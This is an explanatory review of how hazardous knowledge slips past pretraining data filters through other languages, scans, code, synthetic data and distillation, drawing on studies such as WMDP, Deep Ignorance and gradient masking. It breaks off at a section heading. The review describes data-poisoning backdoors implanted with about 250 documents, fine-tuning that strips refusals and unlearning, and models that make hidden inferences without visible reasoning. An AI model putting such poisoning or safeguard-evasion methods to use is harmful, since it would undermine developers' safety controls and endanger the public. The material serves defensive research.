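# How hazardous knowledge gets past training-data filters: other languages, scans, images, code and synthetic data

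## How hazard filters work and what counts as leakage

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from learning to predict the next word in a vast body of text, much of it copied from the public web. That text includes material on dangerous pathogens, toxic chemicals and ways to break into computers, and a model trained on it may reveal it in response to the right prompt. Some developers therefore use a hazard filter, which finds and removes text about a hazardous subject before the model trains on it. The filter may remove whole documents or single tokens, which are the words and word fragments a model processes. These developers want the model never to learn the material, rather than to learn it and withhold it.

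No filter catches everything, and filters work much better on some kinds of data than on others. Hazardous content can still reach the model being trained through text in a language the filter handles badly, scanned pages, diagrams, code, or text that another model wrote.

### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues pretrained each model on 500 billion tokens of web pages. They then trained it on 50 billion more in mid-training (also called annealing), a late stage of pretraining that raises the share of high-quality and specialised data. Half of those 50 billion tokens were new web text, and most of the rest were academic papers, Wikipedia articles and worked instructions.

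After pretraining, a developer usually fine-tunes the model on a much smaller set of example requests and good responses, so that it follows instructions. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes attempts at a task, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. Many developers also use distillation, which trains one model (the student) on the outputs or output probabilities of another (the teacher).

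Each stage of training adds its own data, so a filter on the pretraining corpus does not screen what is added later. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats the data for pretraining, fine-tuning and alignment as separate sources of risk. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline with several points where data can enter. The Beam team filtered the pretraining corpus, ran separate post-training for general ability and for safety, and distilled the two resulting teachers into a single model. Its pretraining filters dealt with duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and the team plans to add detection tailored to "individual harms" later.

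### Why filter at all

The most common safeguard is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The model keeps the hazardous knowledge, and users keep finding prompts ("jailbreaks") that get around the refusals. Refusal training is even weaker for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because users can fine-tune the refusals away.

Unlearning tries to remove hazardous knowledge after training. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued for it partly by contrasting it with filtering. They said that users can restore filtered knowledge by fine-tuning, whereas a company that serves its model through an interface can unlearn the hazardous knowledge just before giving users access. To measure progress, they built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public multiple-choice test that has since become the standard test for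 filters too.

WMDP measures hazardous knowledge indirectly, through questions about closely related material. It sorts knowledge into green (general science, which a model should keep), red (material that would directly help build a weapon) and yellow (precursors, neighbours and components of the red). Its questions come from the yellow band, to avoid publishing red material. Each has four options, so guessing yields 25%. The early paper counted 4,157 questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, but the released set has 3,668, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026). *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), in which Amazon uses the test to gauge how much hazardous knowledge its model can recall, reports that 1,273 of these cover biology and 408 chemistry.

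A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge a malicious user would need, but a high score does not show that the model is dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. Li and colleagues also checked the proxy against 122 biology questions withheld as too sensitive. Two models scored about the same on those as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

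Their unlearning method looked strong at first. It pushed the model's internal activations on hazardous text towards those of a self-described novice. This cut one 7-billion-parameter model's score on the biology part, WMDP-Bio, from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its score on a general knowledge test, MMLU, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Methods of this kind did much worse in later tampering tests. O'Brien and colleagues cite several studies in which a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, undid such safeguards. They also tested circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text, and it quickly failed when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles with no hazardous content. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that a capability already present in a base model is extremely hard to remove, and that most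 frontier laboratories now do at least basic data filtering.

Filtering works less well on some kinds of harmful content, though. O'Brien and colleagues also examined small models from another team, which had filtered the training data to remove toxic and generally harmful text. Those models held up only slightly better under fine-tuning than unfiltered ones, and they were more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that filtering works on precise knowledge, which a model learns from a small subset of documents, but not on ways of behaving, which require no particular facts. On this hypothesis, filtering should work on weapons-relevant science.

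### One filter, step by step

The *Deep Ignorance* filter starts from a collection of scientific papers assembled by the WMDP team. It contains 24,453 hazard-related papers, including those behind WMDP's biology questions, and 66,360 papers on general biology. O'Brien and colleagues set aside part of the collection for testing. They gave 15,231 of the hazard-related papers to Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and told it to extract technical terms that would rarely occur in ordinary text. They then asked the same model whether each term, taken alone, pointed to biological risk. Finally, they dropped every term that had less than 40% of its occurrences in the collection within the hazard-related papers, which left a blocklist of 6,178 terms.

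Next, a simple text search counts the listed terms in every training document. Documents with fewer than two of them stay in the corpus without further checks, and 91.58% of the pretraining documents fell into this group. The search needs no specialised hardware, which matters for a corpus of about 410 million documents.

Those 8.42% can then go to a second-stage classifier. O'Brien and colleagues used ModernBERT-Large, a compact model for analysing text, and trained it on 198,184 labelled documents. Since the reference corpus consisted almost entirely of journal papers, they had a language model rewrite the hazard-related papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles, so that the classifier would not simply learn to recognise journal papers. They also added web pages labelled by Llama. The classifier splits a long document into chunks and flags the whole document if any chunk scores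 above a threshold, which they set at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter would have removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents.

For their two main filtered models, the researchers filtered the pretraining corpus with the blocklist alone, so they removed every document it flagged, 8.42% of the total. The two models differed only in whether the classifier was used for a second review of documents from the mid-training mix. Another model used both stages throughout, and even then filtering added only 0.83% to the computation required for training.

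On held-out test documents, the blocklist's recall, the share of hazard-related material it caught, was 98%. Its precision, the share of flagged documents that were hazard-related, was 58%, and it fell to 44% once the test included web pages. The two-stage check removed 4.96% of the mid-training documents, compared with 9.36% for the blocklist alone. It still mistakenly removed a Wikipedia entry on a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a news item about oil prices, and a programmer's question about protecting compiled code.

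The recall figure is more doubtful than the precision figure. The test documents were papers of the same type as those used to build the list, rewrites of those papers, and web pages the list had already flagged, so the test could not detect hazardous pages that the list would never flag. O'Brien and colleagues say they did not measure their filters' accuracy on the real training corpus because labelling enough of it was too hard. They infer from the effect on the models that recall was good enough.

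### What the filter did to the models

O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch that differed only in how their training data was filtered. On the full WMDP-Bio test, the unfiltered model scored 52.8%. The model whose data was filtered with a blocklist throughout training scored 39.9%, and the one whose filtering added a classifier in mid-training scored 41.2%.

Those numbers understate the effect, because many of the test's answers can be guessed. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models scored between 50% and 55% when shown only the answer options. O'Brien and colleagues therefore built two harder versions. One keeps only the 868 questions that at least one of the three models got wrong when guessing from the options. The other, a "cloze" version with 1,076 questions, hides the options and checks which answer the model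 assigns the highest probability.

| Filter | WMDP-Bio, harder multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Blocklist throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Blocklist in pretraining, both stages in mid-training | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

The filtered models score at chance on the cloze version, with hardly any loss of general knowledge. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language summary of the work, says that the best filters reduce WMDP-Bio performance to near random. That is fair for the cloze results but generous for the multiple-choice results, where the unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance and the filtered ones still score 9 or 10 points above it. The remaining margin may come from leaked knowledge, leftover tricks for answering multiple-choice questions,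 or both, and we can't tell which from the scores.

Unfamiliarity with the test format does not explain the drop. When the researchers gave an unfiltered and a filtered model extra practice on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice documents, both gained about two points and the gap remained. In another experiment, they had a language model rewrite the hazard-related papers so that the science was false, then added the rewritten papers to the mid-training data. This often raised the filtered models' scores, although false text can hardly teach true facts. The researchers suspect that the biological style of the text helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. A higher WMDP score therefore does not by itself prove that hazardous knowledge got past the filter.

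Filtering helped most against fine-tuning attacks. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of hazard-related papers, the filtered models still had less hazardous knowledge than the unfiltered model had before fine-tuning. But O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run many thousands. They expect an attacker's main obstacle to be finding good data, which is scarcer for real weapons than for a harmless proxy.

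### What counts as leakage

Leakage occurs when hazardous content reaches the model through training even though it falls under the filter's policy, the rule for what should be removed. Leakage takes three forms, which need different fixes.

Some hazardous content is misjudged, meaning that the filter processes it and lets it through. In the pipeline of O'Brien and colleagues, this happens when a hazardous document contains fewer than two listed terms or when the classifier scores it below the threshold. Developers can reduce misjudgement by extending the list, retraining the classifier or lowering the threshold, but these changes also remove more harmless text. They can estimate how much hazardous content is misjudged by having experts label a sample of the documents that the filter kept.

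Other content gets into the training data because the filter never receives it. A model might learn from the photographs on a page while the filter checks only the captions, or a team might add a new data source without running the filter over it. The chunking step described above closes one such gap, since a classifier that scored only the opening of each long document would miss the rest. Comparing the list of everything the model trained on with the list of everything the filter processed reveals this content. Sampling the filter's decisions does not, because the filter made no decision about it, and changing the threshold does not help for the same reason.

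Misjudged and unread content can be hard to tell apart, for instance when software has converted a scanned page into garbled text. A workable rule is to check whether the filter and the model received the same input. If both received the garbled text and the model still learned something hazardous from it, the filter misjudged the page. If the filter received only the garbled text but the model trained on the page image, the page counts as unread.

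Returned content is material that the filter removed but that re-entered training through a fine-tuning set, synthetic data (training text that a model wrote or rewrote), or distillation. A teacher model that learned a document's content can restate it in new words, so the original document need not reappear. Both of Beam's teachers were built from the developer's own pretrained model, so they could bring back only what their later training had added. A teacher that another company trained on unfiltered data can bring back whatever it learned from that data. The natural check is to run the filter again on every later dataset, including the outputs of other models.

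### Hard cases

Dual-use text that the policy allows does not count as leakage. Suppose a developer keeps university virology textbooks because medical students and vaccine researchers need a model that understands them. If the model then does somewhat better on WMDP-Bio, the filter has worked as intended and the developer has accepted the tradeoff. The policy may be too lax, but better filtering won't fix that. Drawing the line too widely can also remove useful knowledge. The unlearning method that Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP removed introductory virology and computer security along with the hazardous knowledge.

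All this depends on a written policy. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately avoided defining one and used performance on WMDP-Bio as their target. That is reasonable in an experiment, but a developer who did the same in production could not tell how much of the remaining score came from filtering errors and how much from deliberate choices about what to keep. A hazardous passage inside an otherwise permitted document counts as leakage, since the definition concerns content and not whole documents. This case is common enough that *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* gives it as a reason for filtering individual tokens, because a document-level filter must either keep the passage or discard the good text around it.

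A document that the model retrieves at the time of use does not count either, because no training takes place, but it still poses a risk. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of hazard-related papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract and close to the unfiltered model with it. A filter cannot prevent this, so developers need controls on search tools and on what the model may discuss. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that a company could keep dual-use knowledge out of the model and give only vetted users access to a database of it. If a developer later trained on records of such sessions, however, the retrieved text would enter through training and count as returned content.

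Facts that a model infers from permitted documents are the most awkward case, because they have the same effect on the model as leakage. They don't count as leakage, because the policy permits every document involved, and only a broader policy could prevent them. In practice, inference is hard to tell apart from leakage. Early language models sometimes showed knowledge that seemed absent from their training data, and an apparent inference could always turn out to come from a document that somebody overlooked.

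It also isn't leakage when an outsider downloads a model and fine-tunes it on hazardous papers, because the developer's filter never applied to that data. Resistance to such tampering is a separate property, and a filter with some leakage may still provide a good deal of it.

### English web pages and nothing else

The numbers above come from a narrow pretraining corpus, a deduplicated version of DCLM, which O'Brien and colleagues describe as an English-language web corpus. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, built DCLM by extracting text from web pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and keeping the tenth of the documents that a quality classifier scored highest. They list code, mathematics and "multilinguality" among the things still to add. These steps had therefore reduced the corpus to fairly clean English prose before the hazard filter ran.

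The models were also text-only, so they could not have learned anything from images. A small amount of text in other languages entered through translation exercises in the mid-training mix. The classifier, trained only on English, wrongly removed a passage about drought monitoring from these exercises. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the translations caused the error.

So the 98% recall and the chance-level cloze scores are evidence only about English web text. There is no obvious reason a blocklist of English technical terms would work on a Japanese thesis, and it cannot work on a photographed page that nobody has converted to text. Developers have to measure a filter's performance separately for each such channel. A developer whose corpus includes scanned journals in thirty languages would need labelled samples from those journals before quoting a recall figure for them.

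## How much a model learns from the documents a filter misses

To judge how much a filter's errors matter, a developer needs to know how many hazardous tokens remain in the training data and how much a model learns from them. The developer can calculate the number of tokens once someone has measured the filter's recall properly, but finding out how much a model learns requires experiments, and the few that exist do not fully agree.

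### The missed amount

Suppose a channel, such as a language or a file format, contains h hazardous tokens, and the filter's recall in that channel is r. The filter catches h × r of the tokens and leaves h(1 − r) in the training data. Adding up what it leaves in every channel gives the missed amount:

missed amount = h₁(1 − r₁) + h₂(1 − r₂) + h₃(1 − r₃) + …

In a hypothetical corpus with 100 million hazardous tokens, 90 million are in English web pages, where the filter catches 98%. The other 10 million are in scans, code and other languages, where it catches 30%. The filter misses 1.8 million tokens in the English web pages and 7 million in the rest, or 8.8 million in total. A developer who tested the filter only on English web pages and assumed it caught 98% everywhere would estimate that it missed only 2 million.

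| Recall | English missed | Other forms missed | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English 98%, other forms 30% | 1.8M | 7.0M | 8.8M |
| English raised to 99.5% | 0.45M | 7.0M | 7.45M |
| English perfect | 0 | 7.0M | 7.0M |
| English 98%, other forms raised to 60% | 1.8M | 4.0M | 5.8M |

Raising English recall from 98% to 100% would remove only another 1.8 million hazardous tokens, and raising recall on the other forms from 30% to 48% would remove just as many. It still makes sense to start with English, because each percentage point of recall there removes 900,000 tokens, compared with 100,000 for the other forms. But English recall can rise by only two more points, while recall on the other forms can rise by seventy. If the filter never receives a channel's documents, it misses every hazardous token in them.

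Developers rarely know h, but they can estimate the missed amount without it by labelling a random sample of what the filter kept in a channel and multiplying the hazardous share by the number of tokens kept. If the filter kept 2 billion tokens and 0.35% of the sample is hazardous, it missed about 7 million hazardous tokens. The sample has to be large, because at that rate a thousand pages would include only three or four hazardous ones.

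The formula weights all tokens equally, but a model learns less from ten copies of a page than from ten different pages. The formula also can't be used to judge whether 8.8 million tokens is a lot. To find that out, researchers have to control how much text gets past the filter and then measure what the model learned.

### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used Spanish as a harmless proxy for hazardous knowledge. They had a language model translate all of TinyStories, a collection of very simple English stories, into Spanish, which gave them 466 million tokens of English and 718 million of Spanish. They then tried to train a 64-million-parameter model that knew English but no Spanish.

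The researchers knew which stories were Spanish, so they could choose what share of them to leave unlabelled, to stand in for the text that a filter misses. For plain filtering, they deleted the labelled Spanish stories and trained on everything else. They then measured the model's loss on new Spanish stories. Loss is high when the model predicts the next token badly, so a high Spanish loss means that the model learned little Spanish.

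Plain filtering quickly lost its effect. The model's loss on Spanish dropped sharply when even a small share of the Spanish text stayed in the training data. Just 1% of that text is about 7 million tokens.

Their alternative, selective gradient masking (SGTM), leaves the Spanish text in the training data and tries to control which parameters learn it. SGTM is a variant of gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024. Training computes a gradient for each parameter, which is the direction and size of the change that would improve the prediction. SGTM reserves a few parameters in every layer for the unwanted subject. In the Spanish experiment, it reserved one of 32 attention heads, which combine information from different tokens, and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units that process each token.

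When the model trains on text labelled as Spanish, SGTM sets the gradients of the ordinary parameters to zero, so only the reserved ones change. For some of the text labelled as English (a quarter of it in the runs with perfect labels), SGTM switches off the reserved parameters while the model makes its predictions, which trains it to predict without them. All other text, including the missed Spanish, trains the whole model in the usual way. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, which deletes whatever they learned.

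Missed Spanish text can change any parameter, so it is not obvious why this should help. The hope is that once the reserved parameters hold most of the model's Spanish, further Spanish text, labelled or not, will mainly change those parameters, an effect Cloud and colleagues called absorption. Shilov and colleagues checked this by measuring how strongly each kind of text changed each group of parameters. Spanish mostly changed the reserved parameters, and English the ordinary ones. But Spanish changed the ordinary parameters only slightly less than English did, which is hard to reconcile with how little Spanish the finished model knew. The researchers suspect that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size.

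When 1% of the Spanish was unlabelled, the SGTM model ended with almost the same Spanish loss as a perfectly filtered one. It was somewhat worse at English, about as good as the plainly filtered model was after 80% of that model's training.

Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models on all the English plus increasing amounts of Spanish. They used the resulting curve of Spanish loss against Spanish tokens to convert any SGTM model's Spanish loss into an equivalent number of tokens. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model trained on 144 million missed tokens but learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000.

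They call the ratio of those two numbers "leakage". "Leakage ratio" is a clearer name, because the missed text reaches the model either way and the ratio measures how much the model learns from it. Here it is about 0.7%. For plain filtering it is 100% by definition, because a model trained on badly filtered data is an ordinary model trained on whatever the filter missed. For the 64-million-parameter model, the ratio stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Smaller models, down to 8 million parameters, had higher ratios.

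Under plain filtering, all 8.8 million missed tokens in the invented corpus count in full. If the 0.7% carried over, SGTM would cut them to the equivalent of about 59,000. I don't expect it to, because the missed Spanish was drawn at random from the same stories as the labelled Spanish, so the reserved parameters had already learned what it contained.

 

Real filters miss text that differs from what they catch, such as a thesis in another language or a badly scanned page. Nobody has shown that a model would store what it learns from the missed text in the same parameters as what it learns from the caught text. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) contrasts the systematic blind spots of its own monitors with the random labelling errors of earlier tests. But it studies behaviour that a pretrained model picks up during reinforcement learning, so it does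 not settle the question for knowledge learned in pretraining.

### Removing biology from Wikipedia

In their second experiment, Shilov and colleagues used naturally occurring errors. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using topic labels from Wikipedia's article classification service. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. Articles filed under other topics also contain some biology, so even a filter that follows the labels exactly will miss part of it.

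They compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter deleted only the biology articles, while the strict one also deleted medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. They converted each loss into a compute penalty to make it easier to interpret. A 95% penalty on biology means an unfiltered model would reach the same biology loss with 5% of the training compute.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Culture, geography, history |
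|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Some figures are negative because the filtered models used the same compute as the unfiltered one, and so trained on more text about the remaining topics. The strict filter badly damaged knowledge of neighbouring subjects and removed hardly any more biology knowledge than the weak one. SGTM removed the most biology knowledge and did less damage than the strict filter, but it was the only method that made the model worse at general knowledge. A figure of 95% leaves the equivalent of 5% of the original compute and 99% leaves 1%, a fivefold difference.

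Shilov and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it matched the unfiltered model on biology. The model treated with the unlearning method that Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP needed 13 million biology tokens, the weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and the strictly filtered and SGTM models needed 92 million. The SGTM model may have needed more partly because it was slightly worse overall. It had no clear advantage over a weakly filtered model whose training was stopped early so that both started with similar general knowledge.

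These models are tiny by current standards and were too small for WMDP to give meaningful results, so the researchers had to rely on loss, which may not track what a model can do for a user. They also note that real hazards probably take up less than 4% of a corpus. Later work has applied the idea to larger models. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* reports using it on an 8-billion-parameter model in reinforcement learning and a 32-billion-parameter model in supervised fine-tuning. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) gives each restricted subject its own removable module, so a developer can train once and decide later which modules to include for which users.

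### Filtering single tokens

The Wikipedia filters missed biology because it appeared in articles about other subjects. A model can learn a surprising amount from short passages like these. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents that occasionally contained a few words of French, and the developers found that they could still get basic French out of it. Neil Rathi and Alec Radford give this example in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, where they try to remove such passages while keeping the rest of each document.

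The study used medical knowledge as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and tried to filter it out while preserving biology, which is closely related. A classifier scores every token, and the study tested two ways of handling the flagged ones. In loss masking, the model reads the flagged tokens as context but is not trained to predict them. Removal also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never reads them. This breaks up the surrounding sentences, but it prevents the model from learning indirectly from the flagged text.

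Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. They measured the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown, which is how many times more compute the filtered model used than an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 times for filtering whole documents and more than 7,000 times for removing tokens. A slowdown of 30 times is a compute penalty of about 97%, close to the result of the weak Wikipedia filter.

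The practical difference is smaller than the gap between 30 and 7,000 suggests. On two multiple-choice tests of medical knowledge, models trained with either kind of filtering scored near chance. They differed more in free-form answers to common health questions, where models trained with token filtering were correct far less often than those trained with document filtering. Token filtering also made the models slightly worse at biology.

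All of these results came from a good classifier, with an F1 score of 0.89 on held-out web pages (F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1). To test the effect of a worse classifier, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped a growing share of its labels, so that some medical tokens stayed in the training data and some harmless ones were removed. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Further errors did progressively less damage because less of the filtering effect remained.

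They also found that lowering the classifier's threshold, so that it removes far more text, much of it harmless, partly remedies the problem. The filter then removes nearly all the medical text and most of the neighbouring text, and a large enough model can still learn the neighbouring subjects from what remains. At any given size, however, the model performs worse across the board. Lowering the threshold helps only where the classifier scores hazardous text higher than ordinary text.

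Token classifiers can be trained on fairly crude labels. Those trained on labels for whole sentences or documents did only slightly worse than those trained on labels for single tokens. A large token classifier also outperformed the small, weak one that had labelled its training data, but a document classifier trained in the same way did worse than the weak one that had labelled its data.

None of these tests covers a filter that misses far more in some topics than in others. Random flips lower recall equally across a subject, but a filter built on English papers might miss nearly everything in one branch and nothing in another. *DETER* (2026), which combines filtering medical text with training that suppresses medical knowledge, lists sensitivity to "missed subdomains" among its unresolved questions.

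### A filter that did well on the wrong test

An Anthropic experiment from August 2025 shows how a filter's blind spot can go unnoticed. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) wanted to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the data for a new model. They built several classifiers but had no labelled documents to compare them on, so they had language models write some. The harmless documents were answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and the harmful ones were answers to WMDP questions.

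Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model given written instructions about what to flag, was the best classifier on this test, with an F1 score of 0.96. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94. Running the large model over an entire pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so the researchers used the small one for the full scan. In one variant, they added the large model as a second step.

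The researchers then pretrained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data, keeping the number of training examples equal. Filtering with the small classifier alone lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model's advantage over chance fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Its scores on general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly. As with the *Deep Ignorance* models, it is unclear from the scores how much of the remaining advantage came from missed documents.

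The filter that added the higher-scoring classifier slightly raised WMDP accuracy instead of reducing it. Chen and colleagues call this somewhat surprising. They suggest the cause may be distribution shift, since real web documents differ from the synthetic ones they used to compare the classifiers. They also suspect that written instructions capture the definition of harm less well than labelled examples do.

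Distribution shift is a serious problem for the missed-amount formula because r has to come from documents like those in the channel. Recall measured on model-written answers to exam questions shows only how well the filter catches such answers. In this case the researchers caught the error only because they later trained a model with each filter, which few developers can afford to do for every channel.

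### Whether larger models need better filters

The evidence on how model size affects filtering seems contradictory. Rathi and Radford found that filtering grew more effective as models grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that a small, fixed number of malicious documents can affect a model of any size they tried. Shilov and colleagues conclude from the poisoning result that larger models need increasingly accurate classifiers for the same protection.

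Part of the conflict disappears because the slowdown measures the gap between a filtered model and an unfiltered one of the same size. Loss tends to fall as a power of training compute C, roughly as C^(−b). Rathi and Radford report that filtered models follow a similar law on medical text with a smaller exponent, b′. The slowdown therefore grows as C^(1 − b′/b). The compute an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered one also grows, as C^(b′/b). If b′ is half of b, a hundredfold increase in compute raises both by a factor of ten.

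A larger filtered model falls further behind an unfiltered model of the same size, but it still knows more medicine than a smaller filtered model. How useful a model is to someone seeking help with a weapon depends on what it knows, not on how much more an unreleased version knows. A growing slowdown is good evidence that filtering is worth doing, but it does not show that a filter with the same recall will keep larger models safe.

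Souly and colleagues studied backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Theirs made the model produce gibberish. They pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each on an amount of data suited to its size, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create the backdoor, but 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The researchers found the same pattern with a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German, and when they poisoned fine-tuning data instead.

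The number of poisoned examples needed to implant a behavior is nearly constant in some experiments, but it can depend on how the model is trained. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model needed about 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones to learn a habit of replying in German during fine-tuning, and that 400 were not enough. That minimum appeared to depend on the batch size, the number of examples the model processes before each update. When there were few poisoned examples, adding more clean data also weakened the habit.

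Poisoning is in one respect a fair model of what a filter misses. The 13-billion-parameter models learned the backdoor even though it made up a very small share of their data, so a low percentage of missed text does not by itself show that a model will learn little from it. This supports counting missed tokens, as the formula does, instead of quoting the hazardous share of the corpus.

The comparison fails in other respects. The researchers wrote every poisoned document to teach the same simple association. A subject such as virology consists of many thousands of facts and the relations between them, and a missed document usually contains a handful of these, mixed with other material. The invented corpus has 8.8 million tokens, about 21 times as many as those 250 documents, but we can't infer from this how much virology a model would learn. Souly and colleagues say that they tested a narrow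 set of backdoors, and they leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data.

Poisoning experiments are probably a reasonable guide to how models learn isolated facts that many missed documents repeat, but a poor guide to how they learn the working knowledge that a weapons project needs. A better experiment would keep the missed documents on a proxy domain fixed while the model and its clean data grow, then test the model's knowledge of that domain. Neither Rathi and Radford nor Shilov and colleagues did this, because the missed text in both studies grew with the corpus.

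Rathi and Radford raise the possibility of "U-shaped" scaling, in which filtering grows more effective up to some model size and then less so, because a capable enough model can learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that slip through. They call for tests beyond 7 billion parameters. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) treats it as an open question whether their trend holds for models trained on biological sequences.

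### Learning a subject from permitted documents

The missed amount leaves out whatever a model infers from permitted documents, which even a filter with perfect recall would keep.

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model can work out a censored fact from hints scattered across its training data. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on thousands of short statements giving the distance and direction between known cities and a place called "City 50337". The place was Paris, but none of the statements named it, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres away. The statements represented documents a filter would let through, and the city's name represented the censored fact.

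They repeated this with four other hidden cities. When asked directly which city a code number stood for, the fine-tuned models named the right one 56% of the time on average. When asked what people commonly eat there, they also put an average probability of 57% on the correct dish, even though the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. The models did this without writing out any reasoning, so a developer reading their outputs would not have seen them make the inference.

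The other tasks were more abstract. In one, the models saw only individual inputs and outputs of an unknown arithmetic function, and could often write down its definition. In another, they saw only coin flips and had to judge how biased the coin was. Performance was uneven, and poor in absolute terms when the hidden fact had no name the model could link it to. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers tried both. They suggest the ability may improve with scale, but note that the two models may also have differed in design and in how OpenAI fine-tuned them.

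Inferring a hidden city is very different from inferring a weapons-relevant fact. The models had about 5,000 examples for each city, all in one format and all pointing to the same answer, and they had already learned a great deal about Paris. Real hints would be fewer and scattered among unrelated documents. Treutlein and colleagues judged that 2024 models were unlikely to make the more complex inferences that matter for safety. Today's models are far more capable, so that judgement needs retesting. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) extends this research to cases where a model uses facts from earlier training to explain data it meets later.

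Permitted text can also help a model learn a hazardous subject by teaching general skills on which the subject builds. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier looks for medical knowledge, which is only a proxy for the text that makes a model better at medicine. Some influential tokens contain no medical knowledge, so the classifier is not designed to flag them. Rathi and Radford suggest filtering instead by estimates of how much each piece of training text contributed to a capability.

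It is unclear how much all this matters in practice. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from harmless data that a filter has approved, how much of that data it would take, and how the answer changes with scale. When the strict Wikipedia filter deleted medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well as biology, the compute penalty on biology rose only from 95% to 96%. This is a small piece of evidence that the additional articles taught a small model little biology that it could not get elsewhere. A larger model could learn more from them. The same deletion set the model back by 67% on the neighbouring subjects, which gives some idea of the damage from widening a hazard policy far enough to cover the hints as well.

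## Text in languages the filter was not built for

O'Brien and colleagues measured their 98% recall on English text. A developer who runs the same filter over a multilingual corpus doesn't know, for any other language, how much hazardous text there is, how much of it the filter catches, or whether a model that learns a fact in that language can state it in another. A filter that works fairly well may still miss millions of hazardous tokens in a language with a lot of technical writing, which may be more than a useless filter would miss in a language with almost none.

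### What an English filter does with a foreign page

Nearly all the terms on an English blocklist are spelled differently in Russian and written in Cyrillic, so a search for them finds no matches in a Russian paper, which stays in the corpus without further review.

A blocklist with many species names, gene names, chemical formulas and abbreviations would flag some German and Portuguese papers, and probably some Japanese ones, because scientists use Latin species names whatever language they publish in and usually write the other terms in Latin letters. But Finnish, Turkish and Russian nouns change their endings according to their role in the sentence, so a search for the exact dictionary form can miss the other forms.

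Translating the list helps only in part, because one English term may have several equivalents and a rare English compound may become a common phrase in another language. To remove such phrases in Korean, as O'Brien and colleagues did in English, a developer needs a labelled collection of hazardous and harmless Korean papers. Developers usually translate a list because they have no such collection.

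An English classifier fails less predictably because it also scores pages in languages absent from its training data, and those scores can be too high or too low. O'Brien and colleagues could spot the wrongly removed passage on drought monitoring by reading what their filter had taken out, but they would have had to read the pages it kept to find a hazardous one that the classifier had scored too low.

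### Extending a classifier to new languages

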